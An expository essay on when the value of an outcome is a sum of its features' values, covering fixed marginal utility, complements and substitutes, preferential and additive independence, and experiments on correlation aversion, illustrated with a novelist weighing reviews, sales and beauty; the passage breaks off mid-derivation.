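# When the value of an outcome is the sum of its features: additive goals, fixed marginal utility, complements and substitutes

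## What it means to add up the value of features

A goal is additive over features when the value of a result is the sum of the values of its separate properties. In a July 2024 post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the example of a writer who wants to produce a well-reviewed, bestselling and beautiful novel. If the writer can score the reviews, sales and beauty separately and aim for the highest total, the goal splits into three smaller ones. Ngo's condition for this was that the features have "fixed marginal utility" rather than being substitutes or complements. The phrase comes from economics and has two readings that lead to different formulas.

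Features are one of four things over which Ngo says a goal can decompose. A goal decomposes over time if the value of a whole history is the sum of the values of its moments. It decomposes over space if the value of a large region is the sum of the values of the small regions inside it. It decomposes over possible worlds if the value of a risky prospect is the sum of the values of the worlds it might lead to, each multiplied by its probability. (Ngo drew up the list for an argument that very intelligent AI systems may drift towards simple goals, and that simple goals tend to be sums.)

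### Outcomes, features and values

An outcome is a complete result that can be better or worse. Here, it is one way the novel might turn out. A feature is a property of the outcome that gets a score. Decision analysts usually call it an attribute, as Engel and Wellman (2008) do. A value function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

The economist Kelvin Lancaster (1966) argued in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* that people value goods for their characteristics rather than as whole objects. A diner wants a meal because it is nourishing, tastes good and looks good, and other meals offer the same characteristics in different proportions. Similarly, if the writer cares only about reviews, sales and beauty, those three features determine the writer's opinion of a possible novel.

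Suppose for now that each feature is all or nothing, and that a novel with none of them is worth 0. Good reviews alone are worth 3, high sales alone 4 and beauty alone 5. Three yes-or-no features make eight possible novels, and so far only four of them have a value. An additive value function supplies the rest:

v(reviews, sales, beauty) = f₁(reviews) + f₂(sales) + f₃(beauty)

Each term on the right depends on only one feature. A beautiful novel with good reviews and poor sales is worth 3 + 5 = 8, and a novel with all three features is worth 3 + 4 + 5 = 12.

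Adding up values saves only a few numbers when there are three features, but it saves many more as the number of features grows. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise about someone who cares about ten logically independent yes-or-no matters. These can turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and a complete record of the person's values could need a separate number for each. If the features' values add up and an absent feature counts as 0, ten numbers are enough.

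The 3 for good reviews is the amount they contribute to the novel's value while its other features stay the same. It does not measure how pleased the writer should be to hear that the reviews are good, since that news can also change how likely the other features are. Schwarz gives the example of a flat of 200 square metres. The size may be very desirable in itself, yet news that one is about to rent such a flat may be unwelcome, because large flats tend to be expensive or badly placed. Similarly, suppose that half of all well-reviewed novels sell well, against one in ten of the others, and that beauty is equally common in both groups. The novel's expected value is then 3 + (0.5 − 0.1) × 4 = 4.6 higher after news of good reviews than after news of bad ones, although the reviews themselves contribute only 3 of that difference. Features can therefore be strongly correlated and still have values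 that add up, because the correlation affects how likely each kind of novel is, not how good it would be.

### When features interact

The marginal utility of a feature is the value that a little more of it adds while the other features stay fixed. If a feature is all-or-nothing, its marginal utility is the value added by going from absent to present. The interaction of two features is the value of having both minus the sum of the values each adds alone. Two features are complements if their interaction is positive and substitutes if it is negative. In the table, a novel with neither feature is worth 0, and the third feature is always absent.

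| Features | Sum of separate values | Value together | Interaction | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales and beauty | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 | 0 | independent |
| Reviews and beauty | 3 + 5 = 8 | 11 | +3 | complements |
| Reviews and sales | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 | −2 | substitutes |

A writer might have the values in the middle row because praise for a bad book feels hollow. Good reviews add 3 to the value of a novel without beauty and 11 − 5 = 6 to the value of a beautiful one. Beauty likewise adds 5 without good reviews and 11 − 3 = 8 with them, so the extra 3 comes from having both features together.

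The bottom row would suit a writer for whom reviews and sales are two ways of getting the same reassurance. Once the novel is a bestseller, good reviews add only 5 − 4 = 1, and once it has good reviews, high sales add only 5 − 3 = 2. Adding the separate scores would give 7, but a novel with both is worth only 5 to this writer.

*Factored Utility*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines two features as complements if getting one is worth more to someone who already has the other, and as substitutes if it is worth less. For a traveller, a plane ticket and a hotel room for the same day are complements, because either is of little use without the other and may even be a nuisance. Two outings on one day are substitutes for someone who would enjoy one but find the second tiring. Whether features interact also depends on the circumstances. The same outings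 may become complements if the two places are close together but far from the hotel, because the long journey is worth making only for both.

Even if every feature always makes an outcome better, the outcome's value may not be the sum of its features' values. The writer in the middle row always prefers good reviews to bad ones, but how much they improve the outcome depends on whether the novel is beautiful. The philosopher Weirich (2015), in *Separability*, calls one part of a thing separable from the rest if, however the rest is held fixed, the wholes rank in the same order as the versions of that part. One of his cases is a diner who prefers ham to beef with or without cheese, and who prefers either sandwich with cheese. That ranking doesn't determine whether cheese improves both sandwiches by the same amount. If the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts, the parts are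 separable, but the converse doesn't always hold. Weirich notes that measurement theorists also call separability "decomposability", whereas Ngo's decomposable goals are sums.

To tell whether features interact, we also need to know how much better one novel is than another, not just how the novels rank. Suppose four novels have neither reviews nor beauty, reviews alone, beauty alone, and both. The values 0, 3, 5 and 11 rank them in the same order as 0, 3, 5 and 8, but only in the second set does the value of having both features equal the sum of their separate values.

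### Two readings of "fixed marginal utility"

Marginal utility can be fixed in the sense that it does not change when the *other* features change. High sales, for instance, might add 4 whatever the reviews and however beautiful the prose. If every feature is like this, the value function is additive. To see why, start from the novel with the lowest level of everything and raise one feature at a time to the levels r, s and b of reviews, sales and beauty:

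v(r, s, b) = v(0, 0, 0) + [v(r, 0, 0) − v(0, 0, 0)] + [v(r, s, 0) − v(r, 0, 0)] + [v(r, s, b) − v(r, s, 0)]

This equation holds for any value function, because the intermediate terms cancel. Each bracket is the gain from raising one feature. In general, the bracket for sales depends on both r and s, since the writer raises sales after the reviews are in place. If the gain from sales is the same at every level of reviews and beauty, that bracket depends only on s. If the gain from beauty is likewise the same at every level of the other two features, its bracket depends only on beauty, and the value is a constant plus three terms that each depend on one feature.

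Conversely, when the value function is a sum, a change in sales changes only the sales term, so the gain cannot depend on reviews or beauty. *Factored Utility* calls this a strong assumption because the gain has to be the same for *all* combinations of the other features, so checking it for one mediocre novel would not be enough.

On the stricter reading, marginal utility is also fixed against the feature's *own* level. Each additional thousand copies then adds the same amount, whether it is the first thousand or the hundredth. That makes the value function linear:

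v(r, s, b) = w₁r + w₂s + w₃b + a constant

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are fixed numbers. Every linear function is additive, but plenty of additive functions are not linear. Let s count copies sold in tens of thousands, let b be a beauty score from a panel of readers, and leave reviews aside for a moment. Suppose that

v = √s + √b

A novel that sells 160,000 copies has s = 16 and gets 4 for sales, and one with a beauty score of 25 gets 5 for beauty. These are the familiar numbers, but the returns to sales diminish. The first 40,000 copies add 2, and the next 120,000 add only 2 more. The amount that sales add doesn't depend on beauty. As sales rise from 0 to 40,000 to 160,000, the value of a novel with a beauty score of 0 rises from 0 to 2 to 4, and the value of one with a score of 25 rises from 5 to 7 to 9. The writer can therefore score the two features separately and add the scores, although neither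 feature has constant marginal utility in the strict sense.

The values of two features can stop adding up if diminishing returns apply to something the features produce jointly, rather than to each feature separately. Suppose that good reviews and high sales both make a writer better known, and that the value of the outcome is the square root of how well known the writer becomes. Let good reviews contribute 9 units and high sales 16. Good reviews alone are then worth √9 = 3 and high sales alone √16 = 4, as before, but together they are worth √(9 + 16) = 5 rather than 7. This is the substitutes case from the table.

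For the question of whether a writer can score the features separately, then, the looser reading is the one that matters. It also fits Ngo's text better. He contrasts fixed marginal utility with complements and substitutes, which are relations between features, and he calls a goal "linearly decomposable" when one can evaluate it by adding up evaluations of separate components, without requiring that each component have constant returns. (Economists also have other definitions of substitutes, and features that count as substitutes under some of them can still add up.)

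### Ends, means and counting the same good twice

Adding up the values of features can give the wrong answer if the list of features is bad, even when the features don't interact. Schwarz gives the example of a choice between a small, central flat at £800 a month and a larger one in the suburbs at £600. Someone scores the central flat +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for cost, for a total of −2. The suburban flat gets −2, +3 and −1, for a total of 0, so it ranks higher. The same person then adds scores for the length of the commute and how late they can get up. The central flat gets +1 on each and the suburban flat −1 on each. The totals become 0 for the central flat and −2 for the suburban one, which reverses the ranking.

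The flats are the same as before, but the person has now counted the short commute and the later mornings twice, because "good location" already included them.

The same mistake can happen with the novel. Suppose the writer wants high sales only for the money they bring. Money is then an end, something the writer wants for its own sake (at least in this choice), and sales are a means to it. A plain bestseller is worth 4 and a beautiful novel that hardly sells is worth 5, so the writer should prefer the beautiful one. But if the list gives 4 for high sales and another 4 for a good income, the plain bestseller gets 8 and ranks above the beautiful novel.

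The marginal utility of sales is the value they add *while the other features stay fixed*, and income is now one of those features. More sales are of no use to this writer if income stays the same, so the score for sales should have been 0.

Often a feature is partly a means and partly an end. A writer might want sales both for the money and to be read. Income and readers can then both be on the list, as long as they divide the value between them, with perhaps 3 for income and 1 for readers rather than 4 for each. One way to find the division is to ask why each feature matters, and to keep asking until the answer is that it just does. If sales matter only for the income, and the writer can also earn income from a large advance or a sale of film rights, the list should include income instead of sales, because sales alone would leave out the other money.

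Whether a feature is a means or an end depends on the decision, according to a chapter-by-chapter summary of the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*. A publicist dividing an advertising budget can reasonably treat sales as the end. For a writer deciding what sort of book to spend three years on, sales may be only a means.

Additivity is therefore always relative to a list of features, and Schwarz suggests that its failure can be a sign that the list is wrong. For example, a writer might want a novel to sell well if it gets good reviews but poorly if it gets bad ones. This writer probably wants many admirers rather than sales for their own sake, and sales help with that only when the book is admired.

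This repair has a limit. The writer for whom reviews and beauty together are worth 11 could add a new feature, "deserved praise", worth 3 and present exactly when the novel has both. The scores would then add up, since 3 + 5 + 3 = 11. But the new feature can't vary while reviews and beauty stay fixed, so its marginal utility can't be measured separately. To score it, the writer must already know the value of the pair, which is the work that adding up features was meant to save.

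## Testing whether a sum fits the preferences

Once the writer has a list of features, whether a sum fits the writer's preferences depends on what the sum is for. It may be needed only to rank finished novels from worst to best, or also to measure how much better one novel is than another. It may also be needed to choose between plans with uncertain results, such as writing a safe thriller or an experimental book that could win prizes or go unnoticed. Each use has its own test, and the writer's preferences can pass one and fail another.

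### Ranking sure outcomes

If the sum only has to rank novels whose features are already known, the writer just needs to compare pairs of novels and say which they would rather have written. A group of features is *preferentially independent* of the rest if the ranking of outcomes that differ only in that group doesn't depend on the levels of the other features. The features are *mutually* preferentially independent if this is true of every group.

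If a ranking comes from a sum, a feature that two outcomes share equally can't affect their order. For example, if two novels are equally beautiful, beauty adds the same amount to both totals, so it cancels when the writer compares them. Making both more beautiful by the same step therefore can't reverse their order.

Single features are often preferentially independent of the rest. Engel and Wellman (2014), in *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence*, call this a natural assumption in many settings, because buyers typically want higher quality or a larger quantity whatever else is in the deal. Independence is a stricter requirement for pairs of features. The writer who values reviews and beauty together at 11, and sales and beauty together at 9, meets it only for single features. Each feature makes the novel better whatever the other two are, so each is preferentially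 independent of them. But this writer would choose high sales (4) over good reviews (3) for a plain novel, and good reviews (11 in all) over high sales (9 in all) for a beautiful one. No sum can fit these preferences, because it would have to score sales both higher and lower than reviews.

To test whether a sum fits someone's preferences, we can ask about a trade-off: "If you could have good reviews or high sales but not both, which would you choose, and would your choice change if the book were beautiful?"

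When at least three features affect the ranking, passing this test is almost enough for a sum to exist. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that mutual preferential independence then guarantees an additive value function if some technical conditions hold. The writer must be able to rank all the outcomes consistently. The ranking must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a feature never causes a jump. Each feature must have an unbroken range of levels, like a beauty score that can take any value from 0 to 10. The sum is then unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*.

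Checking every group of features would take a long time, since ten features form 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 groups that include at least one feature and leave out at least one. In 1968 the economist W. M. Gorman showed that, under similar technical conditions, if two overlapping groups are each preferentially independent of the rest, then so are their union and their overlap. It is therefore enough to check nine pairs for ten features, provided that all nine pairs share one feature. For the novel, the writer needs to check only two pairs, such as reviews with sales and reviews with beauty.

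Yes-or-no features don't have an unbroken range of levels, and a ranking of a few coarse outcomes can hide a lot. Take the writer for whom reviews and sales together are worth only 5, and suppose that beauty adds 5 to any novel. The eight possible novels then have these values:

| Features present | Value to the writer | Sum with scores 1, 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reviews | 3 | 1 |
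| Sales | 4 | 2 |
| Reviews and sales | 5 | 3 |
| Beauty | 5 | 3 |
| Reviews and beauty | 8 | 4 |
| Sales and beauty | 9 | 5 |
| All three | 10 | 6 |

In the right-hand column, reviews score 1, sales 2 and beauty 3. Adding these scores ranks all eight novels correctly, including the tie, although reviews and sales are substitutes for this writer. Adding the values each feature has alone (3, 4 and 5) would put the well-reviewed bestseller (7) above the novel that is only beautiful (5), though the writer thinks the two are equally good. A sum can therefore fit a ranking even when adding the features' separate values gives the wrong order.

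### Why two features need a stronger test

When there are only two features, preferential independence is a weak condition. A writer who always wants more sales and more beauty satisfies it automatically. The extra condition is called *double cancellation*. Let a, b and c be levels of beauty, and let x, y and z be levels of sales:

If (a, y) is at least as good as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, y), then (a, z) is at least as good as (c, x).

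To see why a sum must satisfy this, write f for the beauty score and g for the sales score. The two premises become

f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x)

f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y)

Adding the inequalities puts f(b) and g(y) on both sides. Cancelling these terms leaves f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x), which is the conclusion.

Here is a writer who always wants more of both features but violates the condition. The numbers show only how the nine novels rank.

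| | Poor sales | Moderate sales | High sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Graceful | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Beautiful | 5 | 6 | 9 |

This writer prefers a plain novel with moderate sales (2) to a graceful one with poor sales (1), so the step from poor to moderate sales outweighs the step from plain to graceful. The writer also prefers a graceful novel with high sales (7) to a beautiful one with moderate sales (6), so the step from moderate to high sales outweighs the step from graceful to beautiful. In a sum, the two steps in sales together would then have to outweigh the two steps in beauty. But the writer prefers a beautiful novel with poor sales (5) to a plain one with high sales (4), so no sum can reproduce this ranking. An analyst who asked only about the four corners of the table would have missed the problem, because their values fit a sum (0 + 9 = 4 + 5).

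To run the test, the analyst needs at least three levels of each feature. The test checks whether two trade-offs that the writer accepts separately are still acceptable when combined. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved in 1964 that, with two features, double cancellation is enough for a sum to fit the preferences, given technical conditions similar to Debreu's. This approach is called additive conjoint measurement, and *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* credits Debreu, as well as Luce and Tukey, with introducing it.

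Why is there no need to check double cancellation separately when there are three features? The reason is that the third feature can serve as a measuring rod. Suppose the first two features satisfy the two premises above, and add reviews at some level p. Find another level of reviews, q, such that sales x with reviews q are exactly as good as sales y with reviews p. (This assumes that reviews can vary enough for such a level to exist.) Then:

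1. By the first premise, (a, y, p) is at least as good as (b, x, p). Replacing y and p on the left with the equally good x and q, we find that (a, x, q) is at least as good as (b, x, p).
2. Sales are now x on both sides. Preferential independence lets us change them to z on both sides, so (a, z, q) is at least as good as (b, z, p).
3. By the second premise, (b, z, p) is at least as good as (c, y, p), which is exactly as good as (c, x, q).
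4. So (a, z, q) is at least as good as (c, x, q). Reviews are q on both sides and make no difference, which gives double cancellation.

Each step uses the fact that the writer's trade-offs between two features don't depend on the third.

### Rankings that become sums after rescaling

*An introduction to conjoint measurement* points out that if a value function represents a ranking, so does any increasing function of it. Therefore, a value function that isn't a sum can still rank outcomes the same way a sum does.

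For example, let x and y be positive scores for reviews and beauty, and suppose that the value of a novel is their product, xy. The extra value from better reviews depends on how beautiful the novel is, so this is not a sum. But

log(xy) = log x + log y

and the logarithm always increases, so both sides rank novels exactly as the product does. A writer who only wants to rank finished novels can add up the logarithms of the scores.

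Some value functions can't be turned into a sum by taking logarithms or by any other rescaling. Suppose a writer judges a novel by the lower of its two feature scores, so its value is min(x, y). The outcomes (1, 1) and (1, 2) are then equally good, because both have a minimum of 1. If some sum f(x) + g(y) gave the same ranking, f(1) + g(1) would equal f(1) + g(2), so g(1) would equal g(2). Then f(2) + g(1) would equal f(2) + g(2), which would make (2, 1) and (2, 2) equally good. But their minimums are 1 and 2, so (2, 2) is better and no such sum exists.

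### Strength of preference

Often the writer wants to know how much better one novel is than another, as well as which is better. Smith and Dyer give the example of a new doctor who scores five cities where she might work: Ann Arbor 0, Chicago 15, Los Angeles 40, Boston 60 and San Francisco 100. By her scores, moving from Boston to San Francisco would be a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. Taking logarithms of positive scores would keep the ranking but could change which improvements are bigger. To keep both the ranking and the order of the improvements, one can change only the zero and the unit.

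A feature is *difference independent* of the others if a given change in it improves the outcome by the same amount whatever the levels of the other features. One can therefore test the looser reading of "fixed marginal utility" by asking questions such as "Would high sales improve a plain novel and a beautiful one by the same amount?" The preferences of the writer for whom reviews and sales are substitutes fail this test, even though the scores 1, 2 and 3 ranked all eight novels correctly.

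Dyer and Sarin's *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (1979) bases a theory on comparisons of this kind. Smith and Dyer take from it three conditions that together guarantee that a sum can represent both the ranking and the strengths of preference. The features must be mutually preferentially independent, one of them must be difference independent of the others, and the ranking must agree with the strengths of preference. This last condition means that if the writer prefers one novel to another, going from a third, worse novel to the first is a bigger improvement than going from it to the second.

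Only one feature has to be difference independent because, with three or more features, preferential independence already provides a sum that ranks the novels. Any measure of the writer's strength of preference must rank them the same way, so it is an increasing function of that sum. If the function curved, the same step in sales would bring a different improvement when the rest of the sum was higher. Difference independence of sales rules that out, so the function must be a straight line, which makes the measure itself a sum over the features.

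Smith and Dyer wrote their paper as an argument between themselves. Smith thought mutual preferential independence was enough to justify the usual way of building an additive value function. Dyer replied that this condition guarantees a suitable sum exists, but that analysts normally find the scores by asking about strength of preference, and those answers may describe a different function.

Their example is a person who values a life at q × √l × u(c), where q is the quality of the person's health, from 0.2 to 1, l is the number of years lived, up to 50, and u(c) depends on yearly spending. The features are mutually preferentially independent, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. An analyst asks which quality of health is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1. The natural answer is 0.6, since value is proportional to q when the other features are fixed. Similar questions about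 the other features lead the analyst to add multiples of q, √l and u(c).

This sum can rank lives wrongly. If spending is the same in both lives, and the terms for quality and length are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and weighted equally, half a year in perfect health scores 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, while 18 years at a quality of 0.5 score 0.375 + 0.6 = 0.975. But under the person's own value function, the 18 years are three times as good as the half-year.

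To get the right sum, the analyst has to ask how much of one feature the person would give up to improve another. Starting from 50 years, the person would give up 40 years to raise the quality of health from 0.2 to about 0.447, or to raise it from 0.447 to 1. The midpoint on the additive scale is therefore about 0.447 rather than 0.6. Smith and Dyer say that almost nobody asks such questions because they are hard to answer. Analysts should therefore check difference independence as well as preferential independence before they score features one at a time.

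Some economists doubt that strength of preference means anything, because no choice reveals it. Smith and Dyer quote the economist Mark Machina, who wrote in 1981 that if asked to compare two improvements in this way, he would respond "by asking what it meant." Smith suggested asking about money instead. If the doctor is indifferent between $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, at equally prestigious institutions, then Los Angeles is worth $20,000 to her. A novelist could similarly say how much of an advance they would give up for good reviews, which is a choice they could actually face. If they would give up £3,000 when the book is plain but £6,000 when it is beautiful, a sum doesn't fit their preferences.

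Dyer replied that this method makes the same assumptions in another form. To add up the prices, the analyst has to assume that they don't depend on the other features or on how much money the person has. The assumption about money is restrictive, since the doctor might pay more to live in San Francisco if her salary were higher. The assumption about other features can easily fail too. Engel and Wellman give the example of someone buying hard drives, who may care more about fast access if the drive holds a lot of data and less about reliability if it has a strong warranty. They think the independence that additive prices need is rare in practice.

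### Lotteries

A writer choosing between projects doesn't know how any of them will turn out. Each project is a lottery, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function gives every outcome a number so that the writer prefers the lottery with the higher expected value (the average of the numbers, weighted by their probabilities).

The condition for a utility function to be a sum is *additive independence*, which the decision theorist Peter Fishburn studied in the 1960s. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, define it as indifference between lotteries that have the same marginals, meaning the same probability for each level of each feature considered on its own. Suppose two writing projects each offer a 50% chance of good reviews and a 50% chance of high sales, but one brings either both or neither, while the other always brings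 exactly one. Someone whose preferences satisfy additive independence is indifferent between them.

For two features the proof is short. Choose a starting level for each feature, x₀ and y₀, and set the utility of having both at those levels to 0. For any other levels x and y, compare two coin flips. One gives (x, y) or (x₀, y₀), and the other gives (x, y₀) or (x₀, y). Each gives x and x₀ equal chances, and y and y₀ equal chances, so additive independence makes the person indifferent between them:

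½u(x, y) + ½u(x₀, y₀) = ½u(x, y₀) + ½u(x₀, y)

Since u(x₀, y₀) = 0, multiplying by 2 gives

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y)

The first term on the right depends only on x and the second only on y, so the utility function is a sum. Conversely, if u(x, y) = f(x) + g(y), the expected utility of any lottery is the expected value of f plus the expected value of g. The expected value of f depends only on the chances of each level of x, and that of g only on the chances of each level of y, so two lotteries with the same marginals have the same expected utility. The result extends to any number of features.

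We can try this on the novel, treating the numbers from the first section as utilities and keeping the third feature absent. We ask the writer, "Would you rather toss a coin between a novel with both good reviews and high sales and a novel with neither, or between one with only good reviews and one with only high sales?"

| Pair of features | Utility of having both | Coin flip: both or neither | Coin flip: one or the other |
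| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews and sales, as a sum | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Reviews and sales, as substitutes | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Reviews and beauty, as a sum | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Reviews and beauty, as complements | 11 | 5.5 | 4 |

A writer for whom reviews and sales overlap prefers a coin flip that guarantees one of them to a flip between both and neither. A writer who thinks that reviews matter more for a beautiful book would rather take the flip between having both reviews and beauty and having neither. In each row, the values of the two flips differ by half the interaction. The interaction of reviews and sales is −2, so the flip between both and neither is worth 2.5, which is 1 less than the other flip's 3.5. The interaction of reviews and beauty is 3, so the flip between both and neither is worth 5.5, which is 1.5 more than the other flip's 4.

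If a writer's preferences fail this test, scoring risky plans one feature at a time can lead to a bad choice. Ha and Haddawy (2013) give an example in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* where utility is the product of two feature scores. The first plan is a coin flip between scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second gives each of these a chance of ¼ and gives (⅓, ⅓) a chance of ½. On either feature alone, the first plan has an expected score of ½ and the second only 5/12. But the first plan is worse overall, because its utility is always 0, while the second has an expected utility of 1/18.

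This can't happen with an additive utility function. Ha and Haddawy show that it also can't happen if the features are independent under each plan and the writer's preferences between gambles on any one feature don't depend on the levels of the others. So a failure of additivity does less harm when the features are uncorrelated. Reviews and sales are probably correlated, since good reviews help sell books.

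### Why the tests can disagree

A sum that represents strength of preference or preferences between lotteries also ranks sure outcomes, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose a writer's utility is the product xy. The sum log x + log y ranks sure outcomes the same way, so the writer's preferences pass the ranking test. But a coin flip between (1, 1) and (3, 3) has an expected utility of (1 + 9)/2 = 5, while a coin flip between (1, 3) and (3, 1) has an expected utility of (3 + 3)/2 = 3, so the writer prefers the first. Each feature is equally likely to be 1 or 3 in both flips, so a sum would value them equally, and the writer's preferences fail the lottery test.

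Another writer could rank all novels the same way but have the utility function log x + log y. Both coin flips then have an expected utility of log 3, so this writer passes the lottery test. A third writer, with the utility function −1/(xy), also ranks novels the same way. For this writer, the coin flip between (1, 1) and (3, 3) has an expected utility of −5/9 and the other has −1/3, so the writer prefers the latter. The ranking of sure outcomes therefore doesn't determine which coin flip someone will prefer.

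Strength of preference doesn't settle the matter either without a further assumption about risk. Suppose that reviews improve any novel by 3 and sales improve any novel by 4, so the writer passes the test of difference independence, but the writer is cautious and evaluates gambles by the expected square root of total value. A coin flip between both features and neither has an expected utility of ½√7 ≈ 1.32, and a coin flip between one and the other has ½(√3 + √4) ≈ 1.87. The writer prefers the second, although neither feature reduces how much the other improves the novel.

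A preference for the second coin flip can mean that the features overlap, or that the writer doesn't want to gamble with the total. Asking about strength of preference can help separate the two explanations. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* treats judgements of strength and choices between gambles as fundamentally different ways of measuring preferences, and reports that people's answers differ between the two.

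### What people choose

Economists use the term *correlation aversion* for a preference for the mixed lottery, which combines a good level of one feature with a bad level of the other. One early experiment closely resembles the coin flips over the novel. According to Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, Detlof von Winterfeldt asked 18 people in 1980 about lotteries over petrol and minced beef. In a typical pair, one lottery offered a 50% chance of getting both 16 gallons of petrol and 10 pounds of beef, and otherwise nothing. The other offered an even chance of getting just the petrol or just the beef. All but two participants were clearly averse to the all-or-nothing lotteries. Petrol and beef have little to do with each other, so their aversion looks more like caution about the total than like overlap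 between the goods. However, the sample was very small, and some answers implied that people preferred less to more.

Most later experiments use money at two dates as the two features. Andersen and colleagues studied 413 Danes, chosen to represent the adult population, in September and October 2009. Each person made 40 choices between two lotteries. One lottery paid a large amount at one date and a small amount at the other, with chance determining which came first. The other paid either the large amount at both dates or the small amount at both. Some participants were offered amounts of 3,850 and 100 kroner, and the rest were offered other pairs. The dates were between two weeks and a year apart, and within each set of ten choices the probability of the first outcome rose from 10% to 100%.

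People might choose the mixed lottery for several reasons, so the participants also chose between gambles paid that day and between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. The researchers used all three sets of answers to estimate how cautious people were about a single payment, how much they discounted the future, and how cautious they were about the combined value of the two payments. They measured the last of these with a parameter η, which is 0 if utility is a sum over the two dates. They estimated η at 0.32, significantly different from 0.

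For an even chance of 3,850 kroner at both dates or 100 kroner at both, the estimated risk premium (the expected money someone would give up to avoid the risk) was 1,522 kroner. With η set to 0, which makes utility additive, and the other estimates unchanged, the premium was 910 kroner, about 40% lower.

These estimates depend on particular formulas for utility and discounting. Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2020) avoided such formulas in *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk* and also found strong evidence of correlation aversion. Another difficulty with using payments as features is that someone who can save or borrow freely may care only about the total. The two payments are then means to the same end, like the writer's sales and income. Andersen and colleagues assumed that their participants couldn't freely shift money between dates.

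People also differ widely around the average. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, asked participants to value lotteries separately instead of choosing between them, so that the contrast in correlation would be less obvious. Each lottery paid either a high or a low amount at each of two dates. The two payments always matched in one version, always differed in another, and were independent in a third. On average, participants valued the lottery with differing payments most and the one with matching payments least. But depending on the measure, 29–46% of them were indifferent to correlation, as additive utility implies, and 21–31% preferred more correlation.

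The third version is a check on the lottery test itself. When the payments are independent, each of the four combinations has a probability of ¼, so the lottery is an even mixture of the other two. Its expected utility is therefore halfway between theirs, whatever the utility function. Someone who dislikes going from differing to independent payments should also dislike going from independent to matching ones. Rohde and Yu found that most participants' attitudes to the two changes weren't consistent in this way. They concluded that expected utility doesn't describe these people's choices, even with a utility function that isn't a sum. If a writer answers like this, failing the lottery test doesn't show that the features interact, because the writer may be treating probabilities in a way no utility function can capture.

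## Telling complements from substitutes

If a sum doesn't fit the writer's preferences, the writer needs to know which features interact, in which direction and how strongly. For three yes-or-no features, eight values are enough to work this out, one for each combination. The values must measure strength of preference or preferences between lotteries, because rescaling them in a way that preserves only their ranking can change the interactions.

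### Finding the interactions

A writer might value good reviews less if the book also sells well and more if it is beautiful, while the value of sales doesn't depend on the book's beauty. This example uses the values from the first section and adds one for a novel that has all three features.

| Features present | Value |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
| Reviews | 3 |
| Sales | 4 |
| Beauty | 5 |
| Reviews and sales | 5 |
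| Reviews and beauty | 11 |
| Sales and beauty | 9 |
| All three | 13 |

The pairs have the same interactions as before: −2 for reviews and sales, +3 for reviews and beauty, and 0 for sales and beauty. Three features can also have an interaction that belongs to no pair. To find it, subtract the three single values and the three pair interactions from the value of the complete novel:

13 − (3 + 4 + 5) − (−2 + 3 + 0) = 0

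Because the triple interaction is zero, each pair of features interacts in the same way whether or not the third is present. For example, good reviews add 11 − 5 = 6 to a beautiful novel and high sales add 9 − 5 = 4, but together they add only 13 − 5 = 8. That is 2 less than 6 + 4, the same shortfall as for a plain novel. If the writer valued the complete novel at 15 instead, the triple interaction would be +2. Reviews and sales would then add the full 10 to a beautiful novel, so they would be substitutes in a plain novel and independent in a beautiful one.

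Comparing the complete novel only with the sum of its parts can hide the interactions between pairs. Here the novel is worth 13 and its parts sum to 12, a difference of only 1, because the interactions of −2 and +3 almost cancel.

*Factored Utility* points out that interactions are symmetric. The writer can therefore ask how much more good reviews add when the book is beautiful, or how much more beauty adds when the reviews are good, whichever is easier to judge.

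The size of an interaction depends on the unit of value, so it helps to compare it with something familiar. The interaction of reviews and beauty is as large as the whole value of good reviews for a plain book. Gambles give another measure. A coin flip between reviews alone and sales alone is worth 3.5 to this writer. A gamble with a probability p of both features, and otherwise neither, is worth 5p, so the writer is indifferent when p is 0.7. For reviews and beauty, the coin flip is worth 4 and the gamble 11p, so the writer is indifferent at about 0.36. With no interaction, the answer would be 0.5. (As with the earlier coin flips, caution about the total can also push p above 0.5.)

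### Why the definition needs a scale

Lenfant, in *The Discreet Charm of Substitutability*, credits Rudolf Auspitz and Richard Lieben with the first formal definition of "competing and completing goods", in 1889. The economists Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto also defined complements by their effect on each other's marginal utility. If x and y are amounts that can vary continuously, the test is the sign of

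∂²v/∂x∂y

This is the rate at which the marginal utility of x changes as y increases. The goods are complements if this rate is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

The economists Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, rejected this test. They thought that people's choices reveal only a ranking, and any increasing function F of v gives the same ranking as v. Writing v with subscripts for its derivatives, the cross-derivative of F(v) is

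F′(v) × v_xy + F″(v) × v_x × v_y

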